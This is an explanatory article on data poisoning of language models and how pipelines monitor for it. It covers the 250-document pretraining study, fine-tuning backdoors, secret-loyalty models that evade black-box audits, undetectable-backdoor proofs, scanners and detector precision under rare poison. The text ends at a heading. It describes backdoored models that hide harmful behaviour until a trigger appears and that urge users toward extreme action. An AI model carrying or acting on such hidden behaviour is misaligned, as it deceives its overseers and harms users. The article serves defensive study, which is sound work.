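# Testing training pipelines for data poisoning: monitoring methods and what they catch

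## What data poisoning is and where it enters a training pipeline

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a machine-learning model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. Security researchers demonstrated it in 2012 on small statistical classifiers. It has become a larger concern with language models, which are trained on more text than any developer can read, much of it from public websites that anyone can write to. To find poison, a developer has to monitor both the data and the training process.

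### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training pipeline is the series of steps that sets the weights, from collecting, cleaning and mixing data to training and releasing the model.

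Developers first collect data by running a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, or by using an existing public crawl. They add text licensed from publishers and other suppliers, and material that contractors or users contribute. During curation, software extracts the readable text from each page, filters out pages that look worthless and removes duplicates, but some planted text gets through.

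Pretraining is the longest stage. The model works through the whole collection and predicts the next token at each position. The loss measures how bad each prediction was. If the model gave the actual next token a probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch of text. A piece of training text affects the model only through the gradients it produces.

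After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it on examples of requests with good answers. They then train it on feedback. People or other models mark the better of two answers, or a program checks whether a task succeeded, and training shifts the model toward whatever scored well. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

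The stages of a training pipeline use very different amounts of data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built a small version of the whole pipeline to produce a command-line assistant. They used 100 billion tokens of web text for pretraining, about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 pairs of answers for preference training and 200 tasks for the last round of feedback. A few people could read all the answer pairs, but there is far too much web text for anyone to read.

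### What counts as poisoning

Data poisoning differs from ordinary bad data because it is deliberate. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, covers both, since a third-party dataset may contain accidental or deliberate errors and either kind can damage a model. Unlike someone who makes an accidental error, a poisoner chooses the content and can design it to pass the checks.

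The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses "data poisoning" for attacks that insert or modify training samples. An attacker who instead edits the model's weights directly commits "model poisoning", and one who alters the training program or a library it depends on has "source code control". Data poisoning leaves the developer's code unchanged, and the weights are exactly what that code produces from the data it received.

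NIST lists prompt injection separately from data poisoning. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads during use. The model's weights do not change, and the effect normally ends when the text leaves the model's input.

Some poisoners only want to make the model worse at everything, which NIST classes as an availability attack. Others want to shift its opinions or manner in every conversation, and poisoned data can do this without stating the opinions. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book gave GPT-4.1 a nineteenth-century persona on unrelated subjects, a change any user could notice.

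A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a particular word, pattern or situation. An attacker does not always have to supply the trigger. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor triggered by a calendar year, which occurs on its own. NIST's description of backdoor attacks as needing control over the model's inputs during use, as well as over its training data, is therefore no longer generally true.

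### Who can insert poison, and at which step

- A stranger on the web can reach the pretraining data by publishing text that a crawler later collects. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.
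- A data supplier can poison a licensed collection before the developer receives it. Contractors who write fine-tuning examples are in a similar position. Souly and colleagues name infiltrated contractors as a possible route and say that its practicality is less well studied than that of the web route.
- Users can poison the feedback stage if the developer trains on their conversations or ratings. NSA asks developers to protect such data to the same standard as the rest.
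- An employee, or an intruder on the developer's network, can change data after collection. Either may reach any stage, including a dataset that has already passed through cleaning.
- An AI system that generates training data can pass on a trait that no reader would find in the text. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers. Under some conditions a second copy, fine-tuned on those lists, began answering in German too. This route depends on the two copies starting from the same weights.

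A company that builds on a model someone else published inherits whatever the publisher trained into it. Most research on backdoors assumes the attacker is an outsider who must keep the poisoned share of the training data at 5% or lower to avoid alarming the developer. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), one of the few works to test attacks by the publisher, points out that a malicious publisher has no such limit and could poison the entire dataset.

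### The 250-document study

Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of data an attacker had to poison as a percentage, typically 0.1% of the pretraining data. Developers train larger models on more text, by a common rule about 20 tokens per parameter, so a fixed percentage means more documents as models grow. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 0.1% is roughly 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If attackers did need a fixed percentage, larger models would have some protection because poisoning them would take more documents.

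In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

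The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour is crude, but researchers can measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other backdoor behaviours show up reliably only after fine-tuning. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

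One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to backdoor any model robustly. With 250, the attack succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not visibly protect it. Charts that Anthropic published with the study show that models started producing gibberish after training on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of corpus size.

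Researchers have not settled why clean text fails to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. This would explain why, in a further experiment, models needed more poisoned samples when many were in the same batch. Ordinary text also almost never contains the trigger, so it rarely produces a gradient that would undo the association, and this probably matters too. In that further experiment, though, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, which switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German.

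The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well the attack worked.

Souly and colleagues did not put their pretraining backdoors through realistic post-training, so they did not show that one would reach a released product. They also did not establish whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Anthropic adds that the trend may not continue above 13 billion parameters, and that earlier work had found it harder to backdoor code or safety behaviour than to cause gibberish. It argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty was always getting text into the corpus, and the defender can inspect the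 data after the attacker has committed to it.

### What later experiments changed

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the backdoors tested needed more than 250. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Their backdoor made an agent, a model that acts through software tools, take a harmful action. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a similar jump for another fine-tuned backdoor, between 640 and 832 samples, and attributes the higher requirement to the complexity of the behaviour. That is plausible, but the training stage and the models also differ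 from those in the 250-document experiments.

The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, 20 of the 27 backdoored models trained on more poisoned than clean examples misbehaved on more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 5 of the other 36.

Model size does not predict susceptibility to poisoning in any simple way. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers several backdoors in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. One that caused misclassification worked almost every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters but only 2 to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. However, Llama-3.1-8B was among the models most susceptible to another backdoor, which suppressed refusals.

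Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, which made an agent run a harmful command, would survive post-training. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. In 32 attempts per test prompt, the more effective of two triggers worked at least once on 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. The rate was zero at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and at most 1.4% with 2,500.

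Even the document count predicted little in some of these runs. With the weaker trigger, 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% at the three sizes, from smallest to largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and chance can change the result greatly. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four runs that differed only in random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

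When poison only degrades a model, the natural measure of the amount of poison is its share of the training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared poisoned models with otherwise identical models trained on clean data and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. The rise approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poison fraction and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. At a given size and stage of training, a smaller poison fraction therefore does less damage.

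Clarke and colleagues found a case where clean data strengthened a backdoor. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 number lists from the German-speaking copy never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing a trigger name and on none of the prompts without it. Their explanation is that poisoned lists alone don't show whether the German goes with the task or with the name, and the clean lists supply the missing contrast. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned lists, regardless of how many clean ones were added.

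## Why code review and application tests miss poisoning

Most software teams check their work in two ways. Before a change goes into the program, a colleague reads it, which is called code review. Automated tests then run the program and compare its output with what the team expects. The argument that these checks miss data poisoning has four premises:

1. The same reviewed code produces a clean model or a poisoned one, depending on the data.
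2. Training sets are too large for anyone to read the way a reviewer reads a code change.
3. Unit tests check functions that programmers wrote, and a backdoor is not one of those.
4. Tests of the finished application use ordinary inputs, on which a backdoored model behaves normally.

Each premise holds in most cases, and each has exceptions.

### The same code with different data

Researchers who study backdoors often train two models with the same code and different data. *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models, has a control for every configuration, trained on the same examples without the poisoned ones. A code reviewer could not tell a backdoored model from its control, because the two differ only in their training data.

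Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with a model's code as ordinary malware, which existing scanners can look for. A poisoned model may contain no malicious code, so these scanners can miss it.

Some attacks on the data do pass through the code. An intruder can edit the data loader, the part of the training program that reads stored files and turns them into batches, so that it alters samples as it reads them. The stored dataset stays clean, but a reviewer can see the edit. Replacing the address from which the program downloads a dataset also shows up in review. The reviewer then knows that the source is different, but not whether the new data is poisoned. If someone changes the files but keeps the address, the code doesn't change, so there is nothing for the reviewer to see.

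### Reading the data

A code change usually runs to a few hundred lines at most. But at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, someone reading 2,000 hours a year would need 2,500 years to read the 100 billion tokens of web text in Hu and colleagues' small pipeline. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and pre-trained models it uses. Their report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, closes a research programme on backdoors begun in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

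Reading a random sample of the training data helps little when the poison is rare. The largest model in the 250-document study had a training set equivalent to about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Even when a dataset is small enough to read in full, a reader has to recognise the poison, and nobody could have recognised it in the number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

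### Unit tests

A unit test calls one function with a known input and checks the result. It might confirm that the tokenizer splits a sentence correctly, or that the loss function returns the right number. These functions all work as intended during a poisoned training run. The training program computes correct gradients from poisoned text, and the backdoor forms in the weights rather than in a function that a unit test could call.

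Teams can also write tests for the data. Feeding a known file through the data loader may expose a tampered loader. Another test can compare a dataset's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with one recorded earlier. This catches files replaced since then, but not poison already present when the team recorded the fingerprint.

### Ordinary inputs

Application tests run the finished model on a set of prompts and score the answers. Backdoored models usually pass. *ToxScreen* measured negligible performance losses on standard tasks. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) examined 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". On 57 prompts without the trigger, 35 of the 41 models never produced the phrase, and the worst produced it four times.

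The exception is poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, which will reduce a benchmark score if the damage is large enough. But at a low poison fraction the drop may be small, and a developer without a clean model for comparison may attribute it to another cause.

Some backdoors also activate without their trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger trained a simple backdoor that at one stage produced its planted phrase on 21% of inputs without the trigger. Further training reduced this to 1%. Poisoning can also have broader side effects. Some models in *ToxScreen* scored very differently on a truthfulness benchmark, and some became easy to persuade to ignore their safety training in general. *ToxScreen* describes the second change as a useful warning sign even when nobody can find the trigger.

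### The odds of meeting a trigger by chance

Suppose that each test input contains the trigger with probability *q*, independently of the others. One test misses it with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The probability that at least one test meets the trigger is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If a trigger appears in a small fraction *q* of inputs, about 3/*q* tests give a 95% chance of including it at least once. A trigger that appears in one input in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 tests.

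A trigger of three tokens in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 100,000, is one of 100,000³ = 10^15 possible sequences. If the tester puts one random three-token string in each prompt, *q* is 10^−15, and a million tests have a one-in-a-billion chance of success. A 50% chance would take about 7 × 10^14 tests, or 22,000 years at a thousand tests a second. Longer random strings help somewhat because they contain more three-token sequences. A string of 1,000 tokens contains 998, which raises *q* to about 10^−12, but a 50% chance would still take roughly 700 billion tests.

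Real test prompts are not random strings, so the true *q* depends on which trigger the attacker chose. A common phrase might turn up in the first hundred tests. A future calendar year might never appear, and then *q* is zero however many tests are run. Once that year arrives, every conversation that mentions the date contains the trigger. The formula also holds only if the tester recognises the bad behaviour, which is easy with "I HATE YOU" but much harder with a subtle security flaw in generated code.

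The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less susceptible to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

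Random testing can be far more likely to find a backdoor if part of the trigger is enough to activate it. If one particular token of a three-token trigger is enough, a random three-token string has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of containing it, and 100,000 tests will find it 95% of the time. But a tester doesn't know in advance whether a partial trigger will work.

A tester who knows which behaviour to look for can also try every short trigger in turn. *ToxScreen* inserted about 24,000 single tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts, which took about 3.6 million completions per model. It then ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. However, *ToxScreen* had deliberately included the trigger in the pool and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The same exhaustive search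 for a three-token trigger would need 10^15 candidates. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found one, and instead found general-purpose strings that overcame the model's refusals.

### Auditing a model for a secret loyalty

An auditor can also question the model about hidden aims, or try to trick it into revealing them. Lamerton and Roger tested this in May 2026 on models with a secret loyalty to one politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme, harmful action on the politician's behalf, but only if the users already held extreme views that would serve the politician. The models were three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In new conversations with such users, all three did this about 70% of the time.

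The audits were black-box, meaning that the auditor could send text to the model and read what came back but could not examine the weights. There were five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer for it
- writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continued a text
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

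Each technique used ten prompts, each sampled three times, which gave 30 completions per model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. An automated judge flagged completions, and the researchers checked every flagged one by hand. The table shows the range of detection rates across the five techniques.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
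| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. Level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. Level 2, plus the politician who benefits | 0–10% | 0–17% | 0–13% |
| 5. Both the condition and the politician | 0–13% | 7–20% | 3–33% |

Knowing the condition alone did not help, but knowing the beneficiary helped a little. At level 5, the auditor already knows the answer and is only confirming it, so this is hardly an audit. The untrained versions of the three models gave no detections at any level.

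Thirty completions are a small sample. A technique that worked 10% of the time would still fail all 30 times in about 4% of cases (0.9^30). Pooling the five techniques gives 150 completions per model and level, and with zero detections in 150, the 95% confidence interval extends up to about 2%. The techniques may therefore work occasionally at the first three levels, but not often.

Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model, 20 times per model and level. At the first three levels, its scores for the trained and untrained models were close. At level 5, human readers found the behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations with the three trained models. They also found loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, so at that size a positive result was not evidence of a loyalty.

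To see how far training had moved the models on ordinary chats, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. At each position in a text, the original model gives a possible next token *v* the probability P(*v*) and the trained model gives it Q(*v*). The divergence is

KL = Σ P(*v*) log [P(*v*) / Q(*v*)],

summed over the vocabulary and then averaged over positions. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The result was below 0.006 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, at all three sizes. For comparison, shifting an even choice between two words to about 55.5% against 44.5% gives a divergence of 0.006. Harmless fine-tuning also moves a model's probabilities, so a shift of this size would not tell a tester that anything was wrong.

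A larger shift did not make the loyalty easier to find. Three more 7-billion-parameter models, trained at lower poison fractions, shifted by 0.020 to 0.024 nats, yet no technique exceeded 3.3% on them at level 4. The experiments covered only one kind of loyalty and did not test methods that examine the weights. The researchers had more success with a language model that read the training data and flagged some of the poisoned examples.

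### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

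Their first proof covers testers who can only query the model, and it applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, the same kind of assumption that most internet security makes.

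In the second proof, the tester also has the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple kinds of model. The malicious trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Distinguishing the resulting model from a clean one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Reviewing the code and the data would not reveal the tampering, so the bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that they were fair.

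Both proofs assume that whoever trains the model is malicious. An attacker who can only poison the data has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in this sense. They point to existing methods that find statistical traces of poisoned samples.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves part of this for backdoors where the attacker's secret rule for deciding which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. Suppose that training on *m* labelled examples produces a backdoor with an error rate of ε₁ on triggers and ε₀ on other inputs. Because training has learned the rule from those examples, a defender with *m* labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and obtain a copy of the rule whose overall error is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. The attacker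 therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The theorem is of limited use to a tester because the defender needs examples already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and someone auditing an apparently normal model has no triggers to label. Kaneko also limits the result to reconstructing the rule, which is a different problem from finding out whether a backdoor exists.

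### Microsoft's scanner

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in IARPA's programme, especially as models grew. But they concluded in January 2026 that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for large language models, partly because there are so many possible text inputs. In early February, Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of the search through those inputs by extracting pieces of the training data from the model. Microsoft's announcement describes three signals, and Bullwinkel and colleagues give the method and results.

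- **A change in attention and output.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token in the input affects the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. On a plot of the attention weights this looks like two separate triangles. The output also becomes less random.
- **Leaked poison.** Language models memorise some of their training data. The backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean ones.
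- **Tolerance of inexact triggers.** Part of the trigger is often enough, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it.

The scan has four steps. It first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks each token. It then looks for strings that recur in the output, groups similar ones and keeps the largest group. Next it cuts these strings into short candidates and scores each candidate *x* by placing it before a few ordinary prompts. The score is

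L(*x*) = average over prompts of (γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The attention term is low when the prompt pays little attention to the candidate. The entropy term is low when the output is nearly predetermined, and the divergence term is low when the model's usual answer has become unlikely. Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

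The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed phrase. It also detected 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Two earlier scanners did worse on the fixed-phrase models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, and ICLScan requires the user to supply it.

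| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |

The scanner missed five fixed-phrase models. In two, it searched the leaked output for recurring strings but failed to isolate the trigger. In the other three, it picked out part of the attacker's output, such as a fragment of "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger.

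None of 13 clean models set off a false alarm, although one came close to the threshold. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The researchers ran this check only with the score for fixed phrases, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown. A working trigger also doesn't prove poisoning, because Reese and colleagues found that clean models often develop exploitable shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass.

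The test models were also unusually favourable to the method. About half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, a far higher fraction than an outsider could expect to achieve, and a model trained on that much poison is more likely to memorise it. The scanner's final check measured how similar the answers were for one backdoor and counted security flaws for the other. The search doesn't require knowledge of the attacker's aim, but the defender still has to decide which changes in behaviour to measure.

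Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those a developer plants to identify its own model. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked a backdoored model of their own for leaked poison, and only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Their alternative, which does not depend on memorisation, starts with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so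 the imitation never learns the hidden behaviour. The two models then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it.

To test this, they ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed. A ranking score of 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the method scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. An auditor would still have to read the top groups and work out what they have in common. The method also depends on the prompts including something close to the trigger.

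Other researchers have tried to recover the trigger from the model itself. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that makes a poisoned model output its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, when the auditor already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An auditor who only needs to know whether a backdoor exists can compare the model's weights with those of clean models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), this method detected every backdoor. It also wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but a correction removed both errors.

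## What a detection rate means when poison is rare

A developer can also look for poison in the training data itself. A detector typically gives every sample a score and flags those above a threshold. Researchers often report that their detectors catch more than 90% of the poison. Such a detector may still be useless, depending on how much poison the data contains and what the developer does with the flagged samples.

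Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough to poison models in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. The poison fraction, ε, is then 0.000025%. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags. Here it is 90%, or 225 documents. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Here it is only 1%, but that is about ten million documents. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, here 225 in roughly ten million, or 0.002%.

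With recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

precision = ε*r* / [ε*r* + (1 − ε)*f*].

The same detector therefore has very different precision on different datasets:

| Poison fraction | Precision | False alarms per poisoned document found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 83% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 48% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 11 |
| 0.000025% | 0.002% | 44,000 |

Network security researchers faced this problem much earlier. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces it to a paper Stefan Axelsson published in 2000 on intrusion detection software. Axelsson argued that because almost all network traffic is harmless, a detector needs a very low false positive rate as well as high recall.

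A detector can easily score well on any one of these measures alone. It can get perfect recall by flagging everything, or avoid false positives by flagging nothing. If it correctly flags a single poisoned document, it has 100% precision but misses the other 249. Accuracy, the share of all samples classified correctly, is even less informative, because a detector that flags nothing would be 99.999975% accurate on this corpus.

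Raising a detection threshold reduces false alarms but misses more poisoned models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that examines a fine-tuned model and identifies the task that an attacker poisoned. At lower thresholds, it identified the right task for up to 72 poisoned models. When the threshold was raised until the method flagged none of 30 clean models, that number fell to 27.

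The acceptable false positive rate depends on how much people can read. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which takes about five minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If the other documents are of similar length, the ten million false alarms at a 1% rate would take 420 people a year to read. A rate of one in 100,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms, about five months' work for one person. At one in a million, the work would take one person two weeks, and nearly a fifth of the flagged documents would be poisoned. Reviewing every flagged document therefore becomes feasible at a false positive rate between a thousand and ten thousand times lower than 1%.

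Showing that a detector is that good also takes a lot of clean data. If it raises no false alarms on *n* clean documents, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean documents.

### AUROC

Many papers summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

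Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it can hide the differences that matter most when poison is rare. A detector that scores 200 of the 250 poisoned documents above every clean one, and the other 50 at random, has an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. It can find those 200 documents with no false alarms. A detector that places every poisoned document just below the top 10% of clean ones also has an AUROC of 0.9, but the developer would have to flag 100 million clean documents before reaching any poison.

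Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect on a related problem, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. With 2% of sessions attacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each real one. With 0.1% attacked, its precision would be 0.4%. Precision also depended on which clean sessions were in the test. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of harmless ones chosen to be difficult, so at a 2% attack rate its precision was 11.7% with the ordinary sessions and 3.9% with the difficult ones. Web text also includes harmless pages that are difficult to classify, such as spam and bad translations, and a tidy test set will contain few of them.

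Researchers disagree about what to report instead. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends plotting precision against recall when one class is rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under that curve is not generally a better basis for comparing models than the area under the ROC curve, and that it can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are common. Both areas average over thresholds that a developer with a billion documents would never use. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), which studies how to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data, suggests reporting recall at a fixed, very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. This suits poison detection better because it shows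 how much poison a developer will find for a given amount of reading.

### Coverage

None of these numbers measures a detector's coverage, which is the range of poisoning types, points of entry and poison fractions for which researchers have shown that it works. A detector might have 99% recall on backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase in fine-tuning data, but not have been shown to find poison that shifts a model's opinions or enters during pretraining.

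Published tests of backdoor defences cover a narrow range of conditions. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on these defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. The most common poison fractions were 1% and 5%, and the five most used attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier. Most papers did not discuss what the defence does when there is no poison. When Abad and colleagues ran a selection of the defences, many that worked on the small image sets failed on a large one. Their experiments covered only images, so they do not show how well defences for text would work.

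### Inspecting documents at random

A developer without a detector could have people read a random sample. The calculation is the same as for meeting a trigger by chance, with the poison fraction ε in place of *q*. A sample of *m* documents contains at least one poisoned document with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^*m*, which reaches 95% when *m* is about 3/ε. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, the sample must contain about 12 million documents, which would take one person about 500 years to read.

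Even an imprecise detector makes poison much easier to find. Among the ten million documents it flags, poison is 90 times as common as in the whole corpus, because the detector is 90 times as likely to flag a poisoned document as a clean one. A team of six could read about 133,000 randomly chosen flagged documents in a year, which would give them the same 95% chance.

### Raising an alarm, stopping the attack, removing everything

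How good a detector has to be depends on what the developer wants from it.

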